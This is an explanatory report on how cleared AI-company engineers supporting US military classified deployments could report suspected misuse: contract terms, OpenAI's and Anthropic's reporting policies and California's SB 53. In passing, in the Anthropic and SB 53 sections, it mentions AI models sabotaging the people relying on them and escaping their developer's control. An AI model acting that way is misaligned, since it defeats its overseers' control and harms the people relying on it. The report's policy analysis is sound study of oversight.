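# Internal reporting channels for cleared AI company staff who suspect misuse in defence deployments

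## Cleared AI staff in defence deployments and what they might report

An internal reporting channel lets an employee raise a concern with someone in the same company, such as a manager, a lawyer or a hotline operator. These channels are harder to run when the employee works on classified material for a government customer, because the law limits who may hear what the employee saw. AI companies faced this problem in 2025 and 2026, as they placed engineers with security clearances alongside US military users. Such an engineer may suspect misuse of the company's model, meaning a use that breaks the law, the contract or the company's policy.

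The engineer may also have external channels, which lead outside the company, such as to an inspector general (a watchdog inside a government department that takes complaints, audits and investigates) or a member of Congress. If the content and recipient of a report meet a statute's conditions, the report is a protected disclosure, and retaliating against the person who made it is unlawful. Retaliation is any adverse action against a person for raising a concern, from a bad performance review to dismissal.

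The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of the resulting contract papers, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Besides software, the contracts cover work by company engineers and policy experts, who brief officials, run simulated exercises with them and help refine models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

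That early work was prototyping, but in 2026 the Pentagon began moving the models onto its classified networks. In a July letter to the Secretary of Defense, US senator Warren (2026) listed eight companies whose classified agreements the department had announced on 1 May: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI. Anthropic was not on the list, having refused to drop two restrictions on use. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the Pentagon also added an OpenAI product to the tools it approves for unclassified tasks. Unlike staff on classified work, those who support that product can describe a problem to a colleague fairly freely.

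### Clearances, networks and the chain of companies

A security clearance is a government decision to trust a person with classified information up to a stated level. The ordinary levels in the United States are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person can access information only if they also need it for an assigned task, so two engineers at the same company with identical clearances may not be allowed to discuss their work with each other.

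The company needs an approval of its own, called a facility clearance, and it appoints a facility security officer, the employee responsible for its compliance with the rules on classified work. These rules are meant to protect classified information, but they also reduce the number of people who can lawfully receive a detailed complaint. A company's head of safety may have no clearance, and its general counsel may have one but no need to know about the programme.

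Classified networks are separate from the public internet, often with no physical connection to it (an "air gap"). The May agreements cover environments the Pentagon labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 handles information up to Secret, and Level 7 generally denotes more sensitive information. The Jerusalem Post gives mission planning and weapons targeting as examples of work done in these environments. An engineer who sees something odd on such a network cannot copy the log to a laptop and email it to head office.

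There are often other firms between the AI company and the analyst who uses its model. A cloud provider runs the servers, and a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract with the government, may build the model into a larger product. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude reached classified users through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military intelligence and targeting platform. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, points out that the rights and restrictions in such a deal can be spread over several contracts. The AI company's limits on use might appear only in its commercial agreement with the prime contractor, in which case the military user has never signed anything that contains them.

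The legal form of the deal matters too. Tillipman notes that much of the reporting suggests the Pentagon is using other transaction agreements, which are flexible, common for prototypes, and outside the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic's 2025 award was one. OpenAI did not identify its contract type when it announced its deal. Under an other transaction agreement, the parties have whatever guardrails and dispute procedures they negotiated, subject to federal law, so an engineer who wonders whether a use is allowed has no standard clause to look up.

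Forward-deployed engineers, who work with or at the customer and fit the product to the customer's tasks, are probably best placed to notice misuse. The role is older than the 2026 deals. Mobility Engineering Tech's *Google, OpenAI to Lead Development of AI Agents for Department of Defense* describes how Vannevar Labs, a defence start-up, embeds such engineers in particular military units to learn what tools the units need. How much these engineers see of the customer's use is less clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Tale of Three Contracts*, writes that Anthropic's forward-deployed engineers were able to monitor queries, but that outsiders do not know whether the contract guaranteed this or the customer merely permitted it. This matters to anyone considering a complaint, because a customer that merely permits access can withdraw it once the complaint is made.

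### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

The best first-hand account of a classified AI deal is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which the company published on 28 February and updated on 2 March. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense.) OpenAI's three red lines prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

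The contract language that OpenAI quotes lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval. In intelligence work, any handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional bar on unreasonable searches), the main surveillance statutes and Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence gathering. The contract language also bars "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

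Critics, including many of the company's own users and staff, thought this was too permissive, and on 2 March OpenAI published an addition. It bars the department from "intentionally" using the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It also records the department's understanding that this prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of them, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also reported an assurance that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. In a post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a slightly weaker requirement, "a follow-on modification" to the contract.

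OpenAI rests its case on technical and staffing safeguards as well as wording. The deployment is cloud-only, so no model runs on hardware in the field such as a drone. The company keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, meaning the classifiers, monitoring and model training it uses to block or detect forbidden uses. It also supplies cleared forward-deployed engineers to help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop".

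OpenAI relies heavily on its cleared researchers, citing their presence as additional assurance when it answers whether the deal could enable autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Yet the published text neither requires them to report misuse nor gives them a way to do so. It does not specify whether they see live queries, samples or only summary statistics, whom they would tell, or whether the customer can have them removed. In discussions of weapons, a human "in the loop" is usually someone who must approve an action before it happens, but OpenAI does not claim that its researchers have this role. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but someone would first have to tell its executives about it.

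A reporting procedure may exist without being public. An amended contract dated 27 February, one of the papers released to The Intercept, allows OpenAI engineers to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The amendments also include a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It could set out reporting duties or only describe audit logs. The released Google and xAI papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so its absence is weak evidence that they have no procedure.

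Even the agreed text has been hard to establish. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the released papers that sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI's model. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. OpenAI maintains that it rejected the clause in draft. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), the surveillance amendment was reportedly still unsigned the morning after OpenAI published it. An engineer at a combatant command is unlikely to know which version is in force when the government's own lawyer could not tell at once.

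Tillipman quotes Altman as telling employees at a staff meeting that week, "You do not get to make operational decisions." An engineer could easily hear this as advice to keep quiet about a suspected breach, although reporting one is not an operational decision and Altman did not suggest that it was.

### Google's agreement and the staff letter

Google's classified deal became public on 28 April 2026 and gives the company less to enforce. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* relays a report in The Information that the department may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the limits most fully. The parties agree that, without "appropriate human oversight and control", the system is not meant for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance at home and "should not be used"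 for either. Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which claims full discretion over its own settings and filters.

Legal experts interviewed for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) thought there was a real difference between OpenAI's and Google's agreements. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI saw some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance in OpenAI's text, but none in Google's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, called the Google agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI has published only a small part of its contract and that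 other parts may undercut the guarantee.

The day before the deal became public, hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents and several senior researchers from Google DeepMind. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* sets out their argument, which concerns visibility more than war. Google cannot see the queries, the outputs or the resulting decisions on an air-gapped network, so it must take the customer's word that any red line it negotiates is being respected. Harmful uses, they wrote, "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Citizen Digital's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military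 AI contract* quotes one organiser as describing classified workloads as "by definition opaque".

The opacity argument is almost entirely right about the signatories themselves, since an uncleared researcher in London or Mountain View will never learn what the model did on a Secret network. It is less clearly right about the company as a whole. Google described its side of the deal as access to commercial models through a programming interface, including on Google's own infrastructure, and someone with a clearance presumably keeps that infrastructure running. OpenAI's cleared engineers are a direct counterexample to the argument, provided that they can see use as it happens and can tell someone able to act. None of the clauses quoted from Google's contract provides for people in that position.

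About a third of the signatories asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, even though the open letter contained no secrets. According to Quartz (2026), the signatories also wanted full disclosure of existing defence contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees. Such a board would be a kind of internal channel, but its members would need clearances and a need-to-know before they could hear anything specific about classified use.

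### Unlawful use, contract breach and policy breach

Suspected misuse can be unlawful use, a contract breach or a policy breach, and the category largely determines who will act on it. Unlawful use violates the Constitution, a statute or a binding regulation. A contract breach here means only lawful conduct that the customer promised its supplier to avoid. A policy breach is conduct that the law and the contract both permit but the company has ruled out in a usage policy or public statement. Government watchdogs deal mainly with unlawful use and abuses of public money or authority. A company's lawyers care about its contracts, but nobody outside the company has much reason to enforce its policy.

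An ordinary software licence can be breached in many ways, because the supplier can forbid whatever it likes and the customer accepts the list. "All lawful purposes" wording removes nearly all of these breaches. A lawful use then breaches the contract only if it falls under an express exception, and most of the exceptions in OpenAI's original text depend on what the law already requires. The weapons clause, for example, applies only where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. Tillipman reads this drafting as transferring interpretive authority to the government, which decides in the moment what is lawful, while the contractor can dispute the decision afterwards, perhaps months or years after the use.

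OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so a later loosening of those rules would not loosen the contract. If so, a small class of uses would breach the contract despite being lawful under some future rule, because they were unlawful in February 2026. Tillipman objects that outsiders cannot judge how this freeze works without the full agreement. Such a breach would also be awkward to report from the field, since the engineer would have to know a rule that no longer applied to anyone else.

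Removing contractual limits on use is deliberate policy and affects far more than one company. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. The memo also directs the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Conduct that would once have been a contract breach therefore counts as unlawful use if the engineer can show it is illegal. Otherwise it is only a breach of company policy, which the customer has not promised to follow.

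The surveillance clause of 2 March is the main exception, because it covers the use of purchased data, which agencies consider lawful to buy. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in the clause set a high bar for showing a breach. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, points out that the government has for years described its mass surveillance of Americans as incidental to the surveillance of foreigners, and so not intentional. Surveillance described this way could fall outside the clause.

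In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) gives the example of US Special Operations Command buying bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of those users were Americans, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them.

Because of the two words, a person making a report cannot rely only on output showing that the model compiled Americans' movements. They must also show what the user was trying to do, and the evidence for that is in tasking orders, legal memoranda and conversations that an engineer has no need to know about. The meaning of "surveillance" is also disputed. As Laperruque explains, the government has long held that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already has. The clause does mention the "use"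 of commercial data, which suggests a broader meaning, but the laws it cites do not generally define "tracking" or "monitoring".

Some people at OpenAI consider this kind of parsing a mistake. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a defence of the deal from inside the company, argues that the shared understanding between OpenAI and the department is what counts, and that it rules out domestic mass surveillance, including through analysis of commercially available information. An engineer making an internal report could cite this as evidence of what colleagues believe the company agreed to. It would carry less weight against the department, because officials change and their successors inherit only the clause.

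### A hypothetical case

In a hypothetical case, a forward-deployed engineer from an AI company supports a military headquarters on a classified network. While tracing a slowdown, the engineer notices many thousands of queries. Each one takes a phone's movements from a file bought from a data broker, works out where the phone spends the night, and attaches the name of a US resident. The engineer can read the queries and their outputs but has seen no document that explains who ordered the work or why.

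The scenario is invented, but the Defense Department has acknowledged buying commercial data, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, although it has not revealed how much. In her July letter, Warren asked whether the department buys bulk location data and whether it uses AI to analyse what it buys.

The engineer would have a weak case for calling the purchase alone unlawful. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history, and in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it extended the reasoning to much shorter periods. Just Security explains that agencies take the position that the warrant requirement covers compelled disclosure but not purchases. No independent court had tested that position when Laperruque wrote in March 2026. A bill to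 forbid such purchases passed the House of Representatives in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Legal experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) treated buying brokers' data as currently lawful.

Whether the queries are legal could depend on their purpose, which the engineer cannot tell from the query logs. The directives cited in OpenAI's contract require a defined foreign intelligence purpose, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the military for domestic law enforcement. The case for illegality would be much stronger if the names belonged to people who had attended a protest and the list was on its way to a police department.

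The company's public messaging could mislead the engineer. When asked on social media whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercial data at scale, an OpenAI official answered, "The Pentagon has no legal authority to do this." The Intercept (2026) called the answer false, citing a declassified intelligence report that describes the government, including the Defense Department, collecting such data. An engineer who trusted the official would report the queries as plainly illegal, and a government lawyer could easily dismiss the complaint.

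The case looks stronger as a contract breach, at least if the employer is OpenAI. The clause of 2 March covers the use of commercially acquired identifiable information, and attaching names one at a time is hard to describe as an accident. The department could still answer that the task was to find foreign agents and the residents' names were a by-product, or that searching data it already owns is not surveillance. The clause might also not cover some of the residents, since "U.S. persons" in surveillance law usually means citizens and lawful permanent residents, not people on temporary visas. A breach would be simpler to establish if the user belonged to the NSA or another of the department's intelligence agencies. The exclusion of those agencies depends on who is using the system, regardless of intent, and an engineer can often see whose account is running the job. The published text does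 not answer Laperruque's questions about how the exclusion would work in a joint task force that includes intelligence personnel, or if an agency asked another part of the department to run the queries for it.

If the employer were Google, the same queries would probably not breach the contract. It reportedly says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, and experts told Nolan that this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. On one reading, having an analyst review the output would satisfy the oversight condition anyway.

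The third option is to report a policy breach. OpenAI's red line against mass domestic surveillance does not include the word "intentionally" or refer to applicable law, so the engineer could report that the queries appear to cross it without proving anyone's purpose. This is the easiest of the three reports to make, but it has the least force outside the company. OpenAI could still act on it without first winning an argument about the contract, because it retains control of its safety stack and could change a classifier so that the model refuses such queries. Google would have less room to act because it has agreed to adjust its filters at the government's request. At either company, someone with the authority to act would first have to learn the contents of queries held on a classified network.

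## The reporting channels AI companies have set up

An engineer who found those queries would probably first look up the employer's procedure for raising concerns. Few leading AI developers publish theirs. OpenAI was the first to do so, in October 2024. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, this came a few months after a row over the company's non-disclosure agreements, which insiders said appeared to make staff seek permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy that covers one part of its reporting system.

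### OpenAI's misconduct and safety tracks

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, applies to employees, interns, contract staff and anyone else who provides services to the company. OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct is conduct that violates the law, a regulation or OpenAI policy, or endangers workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm its customers, third parties or society.

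At OpenAI, someone who suspects misconduct can tell a manager, the Compliance team, human resources, the legal department or security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, a hotline that accepts anonymous reports orally or in writing. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns any credible allegation of a legal or policy violation to an investigation team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether a violation occurred, then agrees the outcome and any discipline with a manager. If the allegations are serious enough, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee. OpenAI promises the reporter an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and says it will tell them when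 it has resolved the issue.

OpenAI may follow up 30 to 45 days after an investigation closes to ask whether the person who raised the concern needs support or has suffered retaliation. It does this for "certain types of concerns", and its examples are retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. An engineer who reported a military customer might therefore not be contacted.

OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because resolving them takes a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They may conclude that the appropriate people have already made, or are making, the business or policy decision it raises. Otherwise they may take it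 to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

OpenAI says its review of safety concerns "is not considered a formal investigation in nature". A misconduct investigator tries to find out what happened and whether it broke a rule, while a safety reviewer checks whether the right decision-makers had enough information. A reviewer could therefore close a concern about surveillance under the Pentagon deal after confirming that executives had weighed that risk before signing, without anyone opening the query logs. OpenAI gives the two-day and 30-day targets only for misconduct reports. For safety concerns, it promises to tell anonymous Integrity Line users when the review has finished, and warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's satisfaction.

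The design suits most of the concerns it was probably meant to handle. A typical safety concern is a disagreement about a forecast, such as whether a classifier is good enough to launch, and looking for someone to blame would make people less willing to discuss it. The safety track may also reach people who can change the safety stack, whereas the misconduct track ends in discipline, which OpenAI managers cannot impose on a military analyst. But someone has to establish the facts behind a report of suspected customer misuse, and OpenAI commits to doing that only on the misconduct track.

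### Which track a report of military misuse would enter

OpenAI's examples suggest that suspected misuse could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. Its list of safety concerns includes insufficient mitigations for known misuse and features that could enable privacy violations. Its list of misconduct includes breaking laws on the safe development, testing or use of AI. OpenAI also asks staff to report misconduct by third parties it works with, "such as suppliers or partners". Those are only examples, so although a government customer is not a supplier and not quite a partner, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the Pentagon is not a third party it works with.

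Unlawful use fits the misconduct track best. The engineer would not need proof, because OpenAI defines good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred.

A customer's breach of contract doesn't fit well within OpenAI's definition of misconduct, which mentions law, regulation and OpenAI policy but not the promises customers make to OpenAI. If the phone-tracking queries were lawful and breached only the surveillance clause of 2 March, the engineer would have to find a company policy that the queries also violated, or else report them as a risk of harm to third parties. The second option would send the report to the safety track, whose reviewers are not meant to investigate, even though OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to want a breach of contract investigated.

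A policy breach may or may not count as misconduct. The general definition covers any violation of OpenAI policy, but the entry on AI safety covers only "intentional violations". An engineer who has seen the queries but doesn't know their purpose would struggle to tell whether a violation was intentional. The word "intentionally" in the surveillance clause creates a similar problem. It is also unclear whether the three red lines OpenAI set out in a public announcement count as company policy for this purpose.

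Compliance oversees the review process and assigns the report, so the person reporting does not make the final decision about how it is handled. OpenAI encourages people who are unsure whether something is misconduct to report it anyway. The wording of a report probably still affects how it is handled. An engineer who writes that the queries may violate surveillance law has made an allegation, which under the policy goes to investigators if it is credible, while writing that the classifier should have refused the queries describes a gap in mitigations. Both statements could be true of the same queries, and the policy does not prevent someone from making both. Neither report could include the queries, because an ordinary hotline is not approved to hold classified material.

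In a footnote, OpenAI asks contract staff (its "extended workforce") to report to their primary employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A cleared engineer on loan from a subcontractor who suspects a military user of misuse would normally have to tell the subcontractor first, even though it may have no access to OpenAI's contract and no control over its safety stack. The subcontractor would then decide whether to tell OpenAI.

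Anonymity is also weaker on a small cleared team. OpenAI states that it cannot use the Integrity Line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and there is no particular reason to doubt it. But if only four engineers have access to a network, a report about that network could have come from only four people. OpenAI also promises to share reports on "a strict need-to-know basis", but it uses the phrase in the ordinary corporate sense, so the recipients do not necessarily hold clearances. The policy does not mention classified information.

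OpenAI's policy is more generous about external channels. Staff may go to an outside authority without telling the company first, and the policy names Congress, the California Attorney General and three federal agencies for employment, labour relations and securities. It names no inspector general, but a general clause covers every government body authorised to receive reports. On the web page introducing the policy, OpenAI (2026) also cites the technology's implications for US national security as a reason to keep its ban on revealing trade secrets, which is subject to the right to make protected disclosures. In July 2026 that page still carried the January version of the policy.

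### Outside assessments and the October dismissals

The most detailed outside review comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises people inside AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish their reporting policies. AIWI had criticised OpenAI's 2024 policy and discussed its criticisms with the company, which said it was already revising the policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. The policy grew from three pages to 13, and AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical.

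The three critical improvements are a central role for Compliance, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines for communicating with people who file reports. These help someone reporting military misuse less than the score suggests. AIWI welcomes the safety category because it gives such concerns a dedicated review, but that review, unlike the misconduct track, does not include an investigation. The deadlines apply to the misconduct track. The score also combines full and partial fixes, so it does not show how many problems OpenAI has fully solved.

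Of the gaps AIWI found, the lack of an appeal probably matters most here. If Compliance concluded that the surveillance queries concerned a business decision that the right people were already handling, the engineer would have no stated route to the board's Safety and Security Committee. AIWI also found it unclear how independent Compliance is from executives, the legal department and human resources, which would matter for any complaint about a customer that the chief executive had personally defended. Only the policy's appendix for the European Union requires OpenAI to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity, and OpenAI does not explain in the policy how it monitors whether the system works.

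AIWI also raised two legal problems. The policy does not establish that OpenAI's promise not to retaliate is enforceable beyond what statutes already require. OpenAI also does not rule out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report, so an employee who later sued might be unable to obtain them. AIWI said its review was preliminary and based only on the document, and acknowledged that OpenAI may follow some of the missing practices without having written them down.

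Given these gaps, AIWI advises people to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern internally. Its evidence that internal reporting is risky comes from other industries. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. It also reports that 75% of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, so most of the 95% may simply reflect how common internal reporting is. An employer also cannot easily retaliate against someone without knowing that they complained. The figures are consistent with some added risk from reporting internally, but they do not measure it, and securities fraud differs greatly from military surveillance.

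A dispute in October 2026 raised the same worry at OpenAI. Three dismissed workers allege in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI denies this and says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) treats the dismissals as evidence against self-policing. Koch leads AIWI, so this is not a second independent opinion. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes more narrowly that, for now, the labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

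Outsiders cannot tell from the two accounts who is right, but the policy shows how such a dispute can arise even when everyone has read the rules. It protects people who raise concerns. It also has a list of misconduct that includes mishandling restricted data, taking documents outside OpenAI's systems and disclosing information to third parties without authorisation. Someone who gathers evidence for a safety complaint can therefore be accused of misconduct. An engineer on a classified programme would have to be even more careful, because mishandling the evidence could also be a crime.

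### Anthropic's reporting policy and its other channels

Anthropic, whose model reached classified users through Palantir, has published a reporting policy only for its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. In the reporting policy's first edition, as AIWI describes it, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the framework. NAVEX, a commercial hotline service, received anonymous reports, and reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

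Anthropic released a second edition to its staff in February 2026 and posted it publicly on 24 March. According to Anthropic's update log, this edition adds reporting channels and lets employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. An employee can therefore ask whether something would be a violation before deciding whether to accuse anyone. But the framework's duties apply to reports of potential noncompliance, so they may not apply to someone who only asks a question.

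Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, staff may report anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting the report and its findings, and taking corrective action if it confirms the main allegation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, confirmed or not. If a confirmed report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

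On paper, Anthropic's framework is firmer than OpenAI's safety track because Anthropic commits to investigating and to telling its board about reports it has rejected. OpenAI is more specific about deadlines, at least for misconduct. Anthropic's framework requires the company to act promptly but sets no specific deadline for acknowledging a report or updating the person who made it.

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the framework. An employee who thought a military deal was inconsistent with it would therefore, by default, report the deal to the person who had reviewed it. The employee would do better to choose the other executive, and might argue that the report concerns the officer's own conduct and so belongs with a board member.

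Few reports of military misuse would qualify for the channel, which covers Anthropic's noncompliance with its own framework. The framework deals with matters such as chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that sabotage the people relying on them, and the automation of AI research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. If the engineer in the hypothetical case worked for Anthropic, the channel would not cover the phone-tracking queries, even if they clearly broke the law. It would probably cover a report that Anthropic had deliberately left evidence of sabotage by its own model out of its published risk assessments.

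Anthropic has another channel that looks closer to what the engineer needs, an emergency alerting and response system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services. Anthropic lists this system on its Transparency Hub, updated on 23 July 2026, along with a general forum for suggesting safety improvements and the anonymous channel for the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company states that confidentiality protections apply, but describes only the Responsible Scaling Policy channel as anonymous. Anthropic does not explain on the hub who answers an emergency alert, whether any of those people hold clearances, or what happens afterwards.

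Anthropic has a fuller internal policy. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic gave details in a survey of who its whistleblower policy covers, how it protects confidentiality and how it treats external reports. In December 2025 AIWI noted that the policies covering other violations of law and other misconduct were not yet public. Anthropic does not appear to have published them since, so outsiders cannot check which of its channels would take a report about a customer, whereas OpenAI's definitions allow them to check this. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times since February, and none of the changes it lists concerns noncompliance reporting.

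AIWI credited Anthropic with being the first frontier company to commit publicly to monitoring and reviewing its reporting system. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. That promise does not override the secrecy obligations that come with a clearance.

### What California's SB 53 requires

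OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish their policies, but California law now requires one kind of internal channel. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic has nonetheless published a compliance framework for the act.

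*California SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to give certain employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. These employees may use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

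OpenAI's policy does not commit to all of this. AIWI found no promise of monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or an annual notice of employees' rights, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. The company may do these things in practice. The policy does go further than the act in letting anyone who works for OpenAI use the Integrity Line.

"Covered employees" have a right to use the statutory channel. *Labor Code section 1107* defines them as employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which include certain harmful thefts of model weights and losses of control that injure people. LawAI considers the definition ambiguous. It could cover anyone with information-security duties or only part of the safety team. The cleared safety researchers OpenAI assigned to the Pentagon deal would have a reasonable claim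 to be covered, and a stronger one than a forward-deployed engineer who mostly fixes slow queries.

Two other limits could exclude people on defence work. According to LawAI, the act protects employees but generally not contractors, although a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that they are covered. The act also applies only to employment contracts governed by California law, which could exclude an engineer hired in Virginia to work near the Pentagon.

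The subject matter is narrower still, because a catastrophic risk must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be a serious crime if a human committed it. Surveillance alone does not meet this definition at any scale. LawAI points out that the definition also excludes cyberattacks and killings that a human directs the model to carry out, and this describes most military uses that an engineer is likely to see.

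Even a use that met all these conditions might not count, because the definition excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". For example, an autonomous military cyberattack that threatened a billion dollars of damage could count as a catastrophic risk only if it were unlawful. An employee who wants to report a military operation through the channel must therefore judge whether it is lawful, often without having seen the orders or the legal advice behind it.

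Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful government activity can still endanger people, citing atomic bomb tests in Nevada. It also criticises the threshold of 50 casualties as too high and too hard to prove. A state would understandably leave lawful military operations to the federal government, since it has no power to supervise them, but this channel only carries information to a company's own management. A company could learn of a dangerous but lawful use of its model and decide whether it still wanted the contract, without California regulating the Pentagon.

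A separate provision gives a frontier developer's contract with a federal body priority wherever the act "strictly conflicts" with it. If a Pentagon contract allowed only named, cleared people to learn about a programme, the company could argue that the contract bars it from sharing a report about the programme with its whole board each quarter, as the act would otherwise require. The word "strictly" suggests that the rest of the procedure would remain in force, including the monthly updates if the company could write them without revealing anything classified. As written, the provision does not cover a developer whose only contract is with a prime contractor, although federal secrecy law would still apply.

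The engineer in the hypothetical case would probably get more help from an older California statute. As LawAI explains, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that information discloses a violation of the law. It covers reports to a government agency, to a person with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The employee does not have to be a safety specialist or foresee 50 deaths. The section does not cover reports of a lawful use that breaches only the contract or company policy, and the federal statutes on retaliation against contractor staff have their own conditions.

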